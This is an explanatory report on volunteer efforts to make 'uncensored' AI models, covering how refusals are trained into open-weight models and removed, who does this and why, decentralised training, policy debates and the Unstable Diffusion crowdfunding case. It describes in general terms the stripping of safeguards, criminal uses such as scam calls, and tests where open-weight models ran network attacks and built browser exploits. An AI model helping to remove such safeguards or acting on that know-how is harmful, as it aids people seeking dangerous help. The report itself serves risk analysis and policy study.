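# How long grassroots efforts to build unrestricted AI models last

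## What an unrestricted model is and what it takes to make one

An unrestricted AI model is one that someone has made or altered so that it does not refuse requests its original developer would have it refuse. Users more often call these models "uncensored". Most are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Most began as a model published by a company, and someone then removed its refusals and put the result online. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, counted at least 1,055 people or groups doing this between January 2024 and March 2026.

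Much of the activity is grassroots, meaning that volunteers or hobbyists start and mostly run the projects, with no company, university or state in control. Such efforts can last in three senses. A particular group may keep working together, new unrestricted models may keep appearing, whoever makes them, or the models already online may stay available long after their makers have lost interest. One can happen without the others, largely because the work behind them differs so much in cost.

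### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Developers measure the computing used in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. They write the totals as powers of ten, so a run of 10^24 FLOP used ten times as much computing as a run of 10^23 FLOP.

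Pretraining produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to decline requests. It continues whatever text it receives. The developer then adds refusals through fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training that changes how an existing model behaves. The large companies use "legions of workers" to teach their models when and how to say no, according to NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

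Models are trained to refuse requests after pretraining, so a group that pretrained its own model could leave the refusals out. If a company has already released a model's weights, other people can remove the refusals cheaply.

Companies that keep their weights (the model's trained parameters) private run the model on their own machines, so besides training it to refuse requests, they can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse and ban users. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer can't apply those controls to people running their own copies. The developer must rely mainly on refusal training, which is "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

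An "open-weight" model also comes with less than an "open source" one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Volunteers can therefore modify these models but can't rebuild them from scratch. They also have no say in whether the company publishes the next one.

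### Three kinds of work

A community that wants unrestricted models can pretrain a new one, alter one that a company has released, or convert and copy models that others have altered.

Almost no one can pretrain a leading model. Pretraining one takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Companies seldom publish head counts, but the technical papers on large models often credit a hundred people or more. A smaller, weaker model costs far less, and a volunteer project that pretrains will in practice be training one of those. The report adds that distributed training, in which computers in many places work on one model, has made some projects less dependent on giant data centres.

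One person can alter a released model. This used to take time and deep expertise, but by the spring of 2026 Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could do it, and the process could take as little as a few minutes. Consistent with this, 61% of the producers that 10a Labs identified (people who remove the safeguards from a released model and publish the result) had published exactly one model.

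The $400 laptop can run only small models. Even after heavy compression, a model's weights take up roughly half a byte of memory per parameter. Eight billion parameters therefore fit into about 4 gigabytes, which a cheap laptop can manage, but a trillion parameters, the scale of the largest open-weight models, need about 500 gigabytes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing and skill. They are probably right that few people can alter these models, but many more could benefit because, as they also point out, one person who alters a model can pass it on to many others. The recipients still need a machine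 able to run the model, but not the expertise to alter it.

Converting and copying models takes even less skill. The files a producer publishes are often too large for a home computer or in a format that popular software cannot read. A redistributor, someone who converts and republishes models that others have altered, compresses them so that ordinary machines can run them. This involves no training, and much of the work runs on semi-automated pipelines. One of the five busiest redistributors in the 10a Labs data is a three-person conversion service. Another is a student with more than 26,000 converted models, of which only about 6% are uncensored; the rest are ordinary models converted through the same pipeline. The survey includes no cost figures, but a hobbyist could seemingly afford the computer, fast connection and file hosting required, though someone has to keep the pipeline running.

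### Who does it, and why

Nobody has good data on why people use unrestricted models. People run them on their own computers, often offline, so the original developers can't see how they are used, and NPR could gather mostly anecdotes. The closest thing to a count comes from published software built on these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Sexual role play and storytelling accounted for 92 projects, or about 6%, most of them small and little noticed. 10a Labs classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the other 75% as ambiguous.

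These shares are rough, because a language model assigned the labels in a single pass and 10a Labs did not check them against human judgement. Published code is also a poor guide to private use. Someone who writes erotic fiction at home with a downloaded model has no reason to put a program on GitHub, so the figures could easily understate fiction and sexual content relative to security tools.

Privacy is a common reason for wanting an open-weight model. The user's data never goes back to the company, and the company cannot change or withdraw the model later, as AISI notes among the benefits of open weights. But privacy is no reason to remove refusals, because an unaltered open-weight model is just as private. People who remove them usually want something the refusals block, which for several users of the social network X was pornography.

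Security work is a more respectable reason to want an unrestricted model. Testers paid to break into systems or take apart malware make requests that look much like an attacker's. When AISI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the model occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend its systems during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A researcher at a counterterrorism consortium told NPR that police forces may also want an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

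Some people object to the rules themselves. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals complained to NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. This motive can help a project last because it gives people a reason to continue even if nobody pays them and hosting sites turn hostile. The same developer was already working on ways to keep his tool available in case they did.

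Some people also turn to unrestricted models for crime. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI for scam calls got a recommendation for a refusal-removal tool, and in a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. These are single posts, and the second is only a boast. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, offers more systematic evidence that criminals build malicious services on such models.

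### Unrestricted does not mean dangerous

Removing refusals changes what a model will do when asked, without teaching it anything new. Asked how to attack a bank's network, a small model without refusals may give an answer that is vague, wrong or no better than a web search, in which case the missing refusal does little harm. Bengio and colleagues write that for open models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk. Producers mostly work on small models, and those with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of all entries in the 10a Labs survey.

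A capable model can be dangerous even with its developer's refusals still in place. AISI reported that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests on recent open-weight models. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, judged that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulation had no active defenders. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

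So the number of unrestricted models is a poor measure of catastrophic risk unless one also knows how capable they are. But some harms don't require much capability. The counterterrorism researcher who spoke to NPR worried less about the information than about a cheerful chatbot encouraging an isolated person who is planning violence, and a fairly weak model could do that. Small models also improve, so a model size that is harmless today may not stay harmless for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 result that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best AI within a year.

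### How good the open models were in late 2026

People who make unrestricted models by altering existing ones are limited to the capabilities of the best open-weight models, which in December 2026 were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two groups using an index that places models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer.

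The measured lag also depends on the test. On general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. On cybersecurity, where misuse is the greatest worry, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October. AISI's cyber tests had shown a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, which would inflate open models' scores.

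Four companies, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, made all the leading open-weight models named in these comparisons. The three-month gap therefore applies to models that volunteers can download and modify, and it would widen if those companies stopped publishing their weights.

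## The argument that volunteer communities can sustain dangerous AI development

Volunteers have no say in whether companies go on publishing model weights. Some accounts of catastrophic AI risk nonetheless treat volunteer communities as a danger in their own right, one that would outlast any company's change of mind. The case for this has four steps:

1. A community with no institution behind it can produce a model that adds to catastrophic risk.
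2. It can keep doing so as the best AI models improve.
3. Removals, laws and loss of funds will not stop it.
4. Policy must therefore treat such communities as lasting sources of danger.

The last step, the conclusion, needs its own support because a danger can last and still be too small to act on or require too much to reduce. Different writers contribute different steps, and some reject the conclusion.

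### From released weights to volunteer training

The argument originally concerned companies. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because they could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They pointed out that a release cannot be undone, and that people who want to exploit a flawed model have reason to ignore a safer version. They did not expect volunteers to build such models, because a leading training run then cost $10 million to $100 million in computing, which only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford. Volunteers could obtain a highly capable model only if someone released or leaked one.

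*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) described how that might change. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, which is why companies pack them into one building with fast connections. Newer algorithms let each site work alone for longer, often cutting the traffic by as much as a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. A large company can use these algorithms to link its own data centres, which Kryś and colleagues call "distributed" training, although the term in its broader sense also covers the community version. In that version, which they call "decentralised" training, many contributors pool their computers with nobody in charge, so a government has no owner to approach.

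In the most decentralised design, machines join without anyone's approval, check one another's work and reorganise themselves when one drops out. Kryś and colleagues warned that this could let more people build capable models, which would matter most if companies stopped publishing weights. They also warned that training would become harder to detect, because someone could divide a large run into pieces that each look too small to report. It might also become impossible to shut down, because a network with no centre would have "no off-switch". Today, authorities can intervene at the big data centres that hold most of the specialised chips needed to run a large model for many users.

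They hedged these claims, noting that no training system was fully decentralised at the time and that the models trained over the internet did worse on tests than others of similar size. They also expected the largest companies to keep their lead, since a company can adopt any useful technique that volunteers invent.

Their main examples also came from start-ups, in a field that they estimated had raised about $145 million. So the paper is good evidence that scattered computers can train a model together, but much weaker evidence that a community without backers can do it. A network that survives the loss of any one machine may still depend on a few paid engineers to maintain its software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the off-switch warning, but in such similar words that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

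### Three senses of lasting

The word "lasting" weakens the argument because it has three possible meanings. It can mean that a particular group keeps working together (organisational durability), that new unrestricted models keep appearing, whoever makes them (continuity of supply), or that published models stay available even if their makers have gone (persistence of copies).

People can keep producing unrestricted models after the group whose work they use has closed. Suppose six volunteers spend a year writing a set of training examples, publish it along with two unrestricted models, then fall out and close the project. Over the next three years, strangers use the dataset to alter newer open-weight models, and the dataset and both old models stay online. A government would be mistaken to record the break-up as a success, because the supply of unrestricted models continued without the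 group.

Suppose another group keeps its forum, monthly meetings and donors for ten years but publishes nothing after the first year. The organisation has lasted, but it no longer adds to the supply of models. Its early models may survive on other people's accounts or may have disappeared, and a healthy forum is not evidence of either. A list of active groups would include this one and leave out the six volunteers, although only the volunteers' work is still leading to new models.

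The four steps depend on these senses to different degrees. Keeping up with better AI requires continuity of supply, but it requires organisational durability only when the work takes longer than a typical group survives. The claim that nobody can stop the community rests in large part on the persistence of copies, which may not require a community.

### How much volunteers add

Whether a volunteer-made model adds to catastrophic risk depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this the main reply to the early warnings. It defined the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already pose.

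Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst specifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six had not, on their own, shown that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that this did not make them wrong.

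In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to build. The clearest added harm therefore came from small, cheap models and was serious but not catastrophic.

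The 2024 cyber example is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. By November 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox in a controlled test. This doesn't undermine their method, which they meant analysts to reapply as models improved.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

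A weakness of the method is that the baseline moves. Bengio and colleagues warn that if every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable, yet the total increase can be large. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time as well as judge each release.

The danger volunteers add must be measured against the model they started from. If a company releases a model that can carry out a cyberattack and whose refusals rarely get in the way, as AISI found in its tests of recent open-weight models, removing those refusals adds very little danger. Volunteers add the most when a model has a dangerous ability and its refusals do stop ordinary users from using that ability. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. If that continues,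 removing refusals will matter more than it does now.

OpenAI's work before it published open weights in 2025 is a useful example of how to test this argument. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company deliberately altered its model to see how harmful it could become, and compared it with open and closed models that people could already use. The altered versions did not reach OpenAI's "high" capability threshold, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI left the competing open models unaltered, which, if anything, should have made its own model look more harmful by comparison.

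Similar tests of the most capable models that volunteers have altered would provide direct evidence about the argument's opening claim. The evidence would count against the claim if those models gave an attacker no more help than the unaltered originals and other available tools, and strongly in its favour if they gave much more help in a field such as biological weapons.

### Keeping up as AI improves

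The best reason to think that volunteers could keep up is that training a model of a given ability takes less computing each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 10 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in less than two years at the fastest. The range is so wide that it supports almost any forecast, but even the slowest rate would eventually bring models as capable as today's leading ones within reach of a small group.

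If training became cheaper, the leading models would improve too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", through which more people can reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", through which everyone gets more from the computing power they have. Companies with the most chips also benefit from the performance effect, so cheaper training does not necessarily narrow their lead.

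How much it matters that volunteer communities lag behind depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a community five years behind will still reach that level, only later. If a model is dangerous only when it is better than the defenders' AI, a community that stays behind may never build a dangerous one. Attacks on software look more like the second case, at least where defenders fix the flaws they find with their better models. Biological weapons seem closer to the first, since better AI doesn't automatically give a city better protection against a new disease.

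Some researchers doubt that volunteers could train anything near the frontier. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, called this almost impossible on a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing, considered the wider fears overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites. However, according to the article, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, requires less communication between chips and could be easier to distribute. Kryś and colleagues left open how much computing power volunteers could pool, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines.

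Most volunteers avoid these costs by altering models that companies have released. Their projects still have to keep going as people lose interest, and a simple calculation shows when that is a problem.

If 50 projects start each year and each lasts two years on average, about 50 × 2 = 100 projects will be active at any time once the numbers settle. If the risk of ending is also constant, so that an old project is as likely to end as a new one, the chance that a given project survives another *t* years is e^(−t/2), where e is about 2.718.

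| Length of the task | Chance that a given project survives it |
|---|---|
| One week | 99% |
| One year | 61% |
| Three years | 22% |
| Ten years | 0.7% |

Turnover therefore matters little for short tasks but a lot for long ones. A project that needs a week to alter a released model will almost certainly finish, while one that needs three years to gather data, raise money and pretrain a model probably will not. Both could belong to the same community, which would look stable from outside because it would have about 100 live projects throughout.

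Having many projects can compensate for some of this. If all 50 of a year's new projects attempted the three-year task, about 11 would finish. If only one in 50 had the skill and money to try, the community would produce a finished model about once every four and a half years. The odds that at least one group lasts a very long time are also better than the last row suggests. With 100 independent projects alive today, there is about an even chance that at least one will still be going in ten years.

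These inputs are invented, and the assumption of constant risk is probably wrong. Many projects may fail in their first months while a few last for years. Suppose half of all projects last six months on average and the other half last three and a half years. The overall average is still two years, and the three-year survival rate barely changes, at 21%. But the ten-year rate rises to about 3%, four times as high as under constant risk. The average lifetime is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a group will last a long time.

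If members of a failed project also take their code to another one, the community may lose little. But a single event can affect every project at once. If no new projects started, perhaps because companies no longer released weights worth altering, the 100 live projects would fall to 61 after a year and 22 after three.

High turnover alone is therefore not evidence that the supply of unrestricted models will end. Better evidence against the argument would be a long period in which new unrestricted models kept appearing but fell steadily further behind the capabilities that worry people. The most revealing test would be if the main companies stopped publishing weights. If volunteers then produced nothing comparable, it would show that they had kept up only by relying on the companies' models.

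### Removals, laws and lost funds

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a strong version of the claim that nobody can undo a release. A few chips can run a leading model that took a vast number to train, and the weights of the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. Barnett thinks that once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, preventing their use could become "effectively impossible".

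The argument is convincing that copies of unrestricted models last, but it offers almost no evidence that communities do, since one release and a few people with hard drives would be enough to keep a model available. 10a Labs similarly concluded from its survey that once other people have converted and republished an unrestricted model, its availability no longer depends on the producer.

Removing a model from a hosting site can still do some good. Bengio and colleagues write that it creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Removal therefore helps against harms that many casual users commit, such as making fake sexual images, but offers little protection against a catastrophe that needs only one determined group.

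The history of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, offers some evidence about how well laws work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares them with self-driving cars. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, Uber suspended its autonomous driving, several states tightened their rules, and the measured risk returned to its earlier level within 12 months. The government had only a few identifiable companies to regulate. Deepfake tools, by contrast, spread through public code sites, where people copied them thousands of times before any rules existed. The paper finds that neither a 2019 contest to improve deepfake detection nor the European Union's AI Act of August 2024 reduced the risk.

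The comparison is suggestive but a weak test of whether laws work, because a detection contest places no obligation on anyone and most of the AI Act's obligations did not yet apply in August 2024. The paper recommends acting on the services that scattered users share, such as hosting sites and cloud computing. Milton Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest sceptic, thinks even this would fail as a general approach. In his view, AI runs on "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing.

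A failed fundraising campaign could easily end a community that is trying to pretrain a model, but losing funds would hardly affect someone who alters small models on a laptop.

A drop in supply that lasted more than a few months after one of these shocks would count against the claim that nothing can stop volunteers. The drop would have to appear across all the places where people publish models, because a fall on one site may only mean that people have moved to another. If old models stayed available but new ones stopped appearing, the claim would hold only for keeping copies available, not for development.

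### What policy would have to assume

People who agree that released models stay released draw opposite conclusions. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows which release or technical advance will make control impossible. His recommendations include tracking existing AI chips and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power through the cloud instead. He also wants to keep open the option of a stricter international regime, in which states would restrict research on distributed training as well. These measures would affect hobbyists, though he considers the near-term drawbacks relatively small.

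Others respond to the difficulty of control by calling for preparation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also prepare for AI's effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and urges greater awareness of their risks and more resilience to them.

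In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a common argument that advanced AI will make massively harmful attacks much easier, and that enough people would carry them out that governments must stop the technology from spreading. She proposes instead using "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. That time may be short. If the October estimate is right and open-weight models trail by six or seven months on cybersecurity, defenders have about that long to prepare. Someone who removes a new model's refusals in a few minutes barely shortens that period.

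The other objection is the effort that controls would take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The chips needed to pretrain a leading model are also something of a bottleneck, but there is none on copying a finished model, so the nuclear comparison fits companies better than volunteers sharing files.

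In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration saw too little evidence to restrict open-weight models, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It advised the government to prepare to track them and to step in as they became more capable. Kryś and colleagues were similarly cautious about community training, writing that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences are good enough.

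Volunteer communities may be the wrong target for policy even if every earlier step of the argument is true. If they depend on a handful of companies for model weights, a government that wants to reduce that supply can negotiate with the companies before they release a model, which is easier than pursuing a thousand producers afterwards. Evidence that such agreements sharply reduced the flow of dangerous models would weaken the case for targeting volunteers. That case would be much stronger if communities kept producing dangerous models after the companies stopped supplying weights.

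## Raising money from the public

A volunteer group that wants to rent a lot of computing power or pretrain its own model has to ask its supporters for money. The usual way is crowdfunding, collecting small sums from many people online.

Most research on crowdfunding concerns Kickstarter, the largest site where backers receive a reward, often an early copy of the product, instead of a share in the business. A creator sets a target and a deadline, and Kickstarter collects the pledges only if they reach the target in time. A "failure rate" for crowdfunding may count campaigns that missed their targets, campaigns that the site removed, products that arrived late or products that never arrived. These four rates range from under 1% to about 75%.

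### Four kinds of failure

Kickstarter keeps a running count of campaigns that reach their targets, which Expanded Ramblings' *Kickstarter Statistics (2026)* copied early that year. For evidence on campaign removals, *Unveiling Crowdfunding Futures* (Pipitò and Macca, 2024) analysed records that a Kickstarter enthusiast had collected from the site. The best evidence on delivery comes from two studies by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. For *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014), two assistants checked which funded projects had delivered by the promised date. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015) surveyed 47,188 backers about whether they had received their rewards.

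| What went wrong | How often | Among |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign missed its target | 57% overall, 75% in technology | 686,810 campaigns launched by early 2026 |
| Kickstarter removed the campaign | 0.49% | 373,570 campaigns |
| The product was not ready on time | 75% | 381 funded design and technology projects |
| The product never came, or was not what the creator had promised | About 9% | 30,323 funded projects |

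The rates for missed targets and removals cover all campaigns, while the delivery rates cover only those that met their target. At these rates, about 75 of every 100 technology campaigns miss their target, and about two of the remaining 25 never deliver.

Campaigns that miss their target usually fall far short. Among the 48,526 American campaigns in Mollick's 2014 data, those that failed had raised 10.3% of their goal on average, and only 3% had reached half. The success rate has risen since then, though this is hard to see in the all-time rate. Kickstarter's *Stats* page showed 257,336 successes and 364,448 failures in April 2024. Subtracting those from the early 2026 totals gives a success rate of about 56% for campaigns that ended between those dates, and roughly 40% for those in technology.

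Crowdfunding campaigns usually raise small sums. The median successful campaign in early 2026 raised $7,060, according to TCF's *Q1 2026 Crowdfunding Report* (2026). By April 2024, only 225 of about 53,900 completed technology campaigns, or 0.4%, had raised $1 million or more. All the technology campaigns in Kickstarter's history have attracted about $2 billion in pledges, enough to pay for only a few leading AI models. Crowdfunding can therefore pay for altering a model or pretraining a small one, but almost certainly not for competing with the large companies.

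Only 0.49% of campaigns were removed, but that average includes albums, board games and kitchen gadgets, most of which are uncontroversial. It is a poor guide to the risk for a group whose purpose is to make what other developers refuse to. Creators cancelled another 10.35% of campaigns, for reasons not given in the data. Some may have been trying to avoid removal, and others may have wanted to start again.

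Mollick's figure for lateness includes projects that were only slightly overdue. Of the 381 projects, a quarter delivered on time, about 42% delivered late, and 33% had not delivered when he stopped counting in July 2012. The unfinished projects were 2.4 months behind on average by then. In the later survey, 65% of backers agreed that their reward had come on time, according to ICv2, a trade news site. They were judging projects of every kind from memory, whereas Mollick's assistants had checked design and technology projects against their promised dates.

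The 9% figure for non-delivery depends on how disagreements between backers are counted. Mollick wrote to 456,751 backers and about a tenth replied, on average fewer than two per project. The failure rate is 9.95% if one unhappy backer is enough to make a project a failure, 8.6% if at least half must be unhappy, and 5.6% if all of them must be. Mollick gives a possible range of 5% to 14%. GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail* reported that another 18.8% of respondents were still waiting and still hopeful, so the final rate depends partly on how many of them eventually received their rewards. The earlier study found that only 3.6% of projects had issued refunds or stopped answering backers, but it looked at them much sooner after their deadlines.

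### Why a model is not like a gadget

Kickstarter backers usually pay once for an object that keeps working, but an AI model goes out of date quickly, so a group that wants to keep up must raise money repeatedly. Even with an 80% chance of success each time, three campaigns in a row would all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). At Kickstarter's all-time success rate for technology projects, the chance is under 2%.

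That second figure is surely too pessimistic for a group that has already succeeded once, because the group can ask the same people again. More than a third of Kickstarter's 25 million backers have pledged more than once.

A model should also be easier to deliver than a gadget. The creators of the best-funded projects of 2012 blamed their delays on manufacturing, shipping, certification and unexpected growth. Most of these problems don't apply to a file that people download. But a training run can use up the whole budget and produce a model that isn't worth using, even if backers receive it on time.

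Delivering a first product is also weak evidence of whether a group will survive. *After the Campaign* (Mollick and Kuppuswamy, 2014) surveyed the creators of larger design, technology and video game projects that had finished fundraising by July 2012. Over 90% of the funded projects in the survey were still active at the end of 2013. But only 39% of funded creators responded, and those who had given up had less reason to reply. If every creator who didn't respond had closed down, the share still active would be about a third.

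Many of the survivors had also become businesses, with 32% of funded projects reporting more than $100,000 in yearly revenue. A group that gives its models away has no such income. Creators whose campaigns had failed may be more relevant to volunteers, and 60% of them said they had carried on with the idea anyway. That figure comes from at most 128 people, again probably the more persistent ones. Still, it fits the general picture that hobby projects can continue after the money runs out.

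### The Unstable Diffusion campaign

The best-known attempt to crowdfund an unrestricted model was for one that generates images. In August 2022, the company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Within weeks, a group called Unstable Diffusion formed to make the pictures that Stability AI did not want its model to make, mainly pornography. By December, the group's server on the chat service Discord had about 97,000 members, according to *Unstable Diffusion AI* (2026), a guide from the payments company Plisio.

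In its pitch, quoted in Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, the group called itself "born out of a grassroots community effort". This was only partly true, because although volunteers helped assemble the training images, the group already had a chief executive, Arman Chaudhry, and a parent company.

Unstable Diffusion opened a Kickstarter campaign on 9 December 2022 with a target of $25,000. It said that sum would let it train a new model on 75 million images. According to WN Hub's *Kickstarter updates its AI art policy following suspension of Unstable Diffusion campaign*, about 25 million would be anime and cosplay pictures and another 25 million would come from sites where artists post their work. The rest would be photographs. The group also promised to exclude all children from its data.

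Naming the artists' sites led artists to object that the group would be using their work without consent, and several pressed Kickstarter on social media to remove the campaign. Kickstarter suspended it on 21 December. By then 867 backers had pledged $56,177, according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art*. Kickstarter had not charged any of them because the deadline had not arrived, so the group received nothing. Suspensions are permanent, as the company explains in *What happens when a project is suspended*.

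Kickstarter never said publicly which rule the group had broken. Its notice to backers, which a user posted on a games forum under the title *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, gave only general grounds for suspension. Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, wrote that the company was on the side of "creative work and the humans behind that work". He said it was considering whether AI projects copy artists through their training data, exploit a community or put anyone at risk. The company told reporters it had not banned all AI art.

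Chaudhry accused Kickstarter of "capitulation to a loud subset of artists", and the group began taking donations through its own website. By January the group said it had raised $30,000 and planned a new appeal on the 10th, according to Business Insider's *An AI porn lobby group had its fundraising campaign booted off Kickstarter*.

Later events are less certain. Plisio puts total direct donations at about $26,000, less than the group had already reported in January. It also describes a paid website, still running in 2026, where subscribers generate images with models the group trained itself on more than 30 million adult images. On Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, the group had 149 paying supporters in April 2026 and took in about $1,998 a month, down from a peak of around $2,500 in late 2022. Plisio sells payment services, so it has an interest in the subject, and its guide is a weak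 source for exact figures.

If the account is roughly right, the organisation has lasted at least three and a half years by turning into a business. It is unclear whether it ever released the open model that its backers had tried to pay for. Plisio also reports that most users of this kind now prefer models made by people with no connection to the group. New models therefore kept appearing, but the community that had asked the public for money no longer led their development.

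### Weak demand or a hostile platform?

The campaign failed despite having many supporters. It raised more than twice its target, which only about one in nine funded projects did in Mollick's 2014 data, and it had seven times as many backers as the average funded project. Kickstarter's decision alone cost the group $56,177.

Even if every backer belonged to the Discord server, fewer than 1% of its 97,000 members pledged anything. The others may have been curious, short of money or content to use whatever appeared for free. The size of a server is therefore a poor guide to how many people would pay to keep a project alive.

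After losing Kickstarter, the group replaced about half of the lost pledges within weeks, if its own figure is correct. Its later Patreon income comes to almost $24,000 a year, close to the original Kickstarter target. The case is good evidence that one platform can stop a group from collecting a lump sum, but rather poor evidence that it can cut off the group's funding altogether. The case also concerns pornographic images, which people have long been willing to pay for. Supporters of a text model that answers forbidden questions might be less generous.

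Unstable Diffusion's campaign is essentially the only well-documented attempt to crowdfund an unrestricted model, and it became well documented because it caused a row. Successful campaigns to compare it with are hard to find. Reporters would have had nothing to write about if a group had quietly raised $3,000 to rent computers and then published its model, or if a campaign had attracted no pledges.

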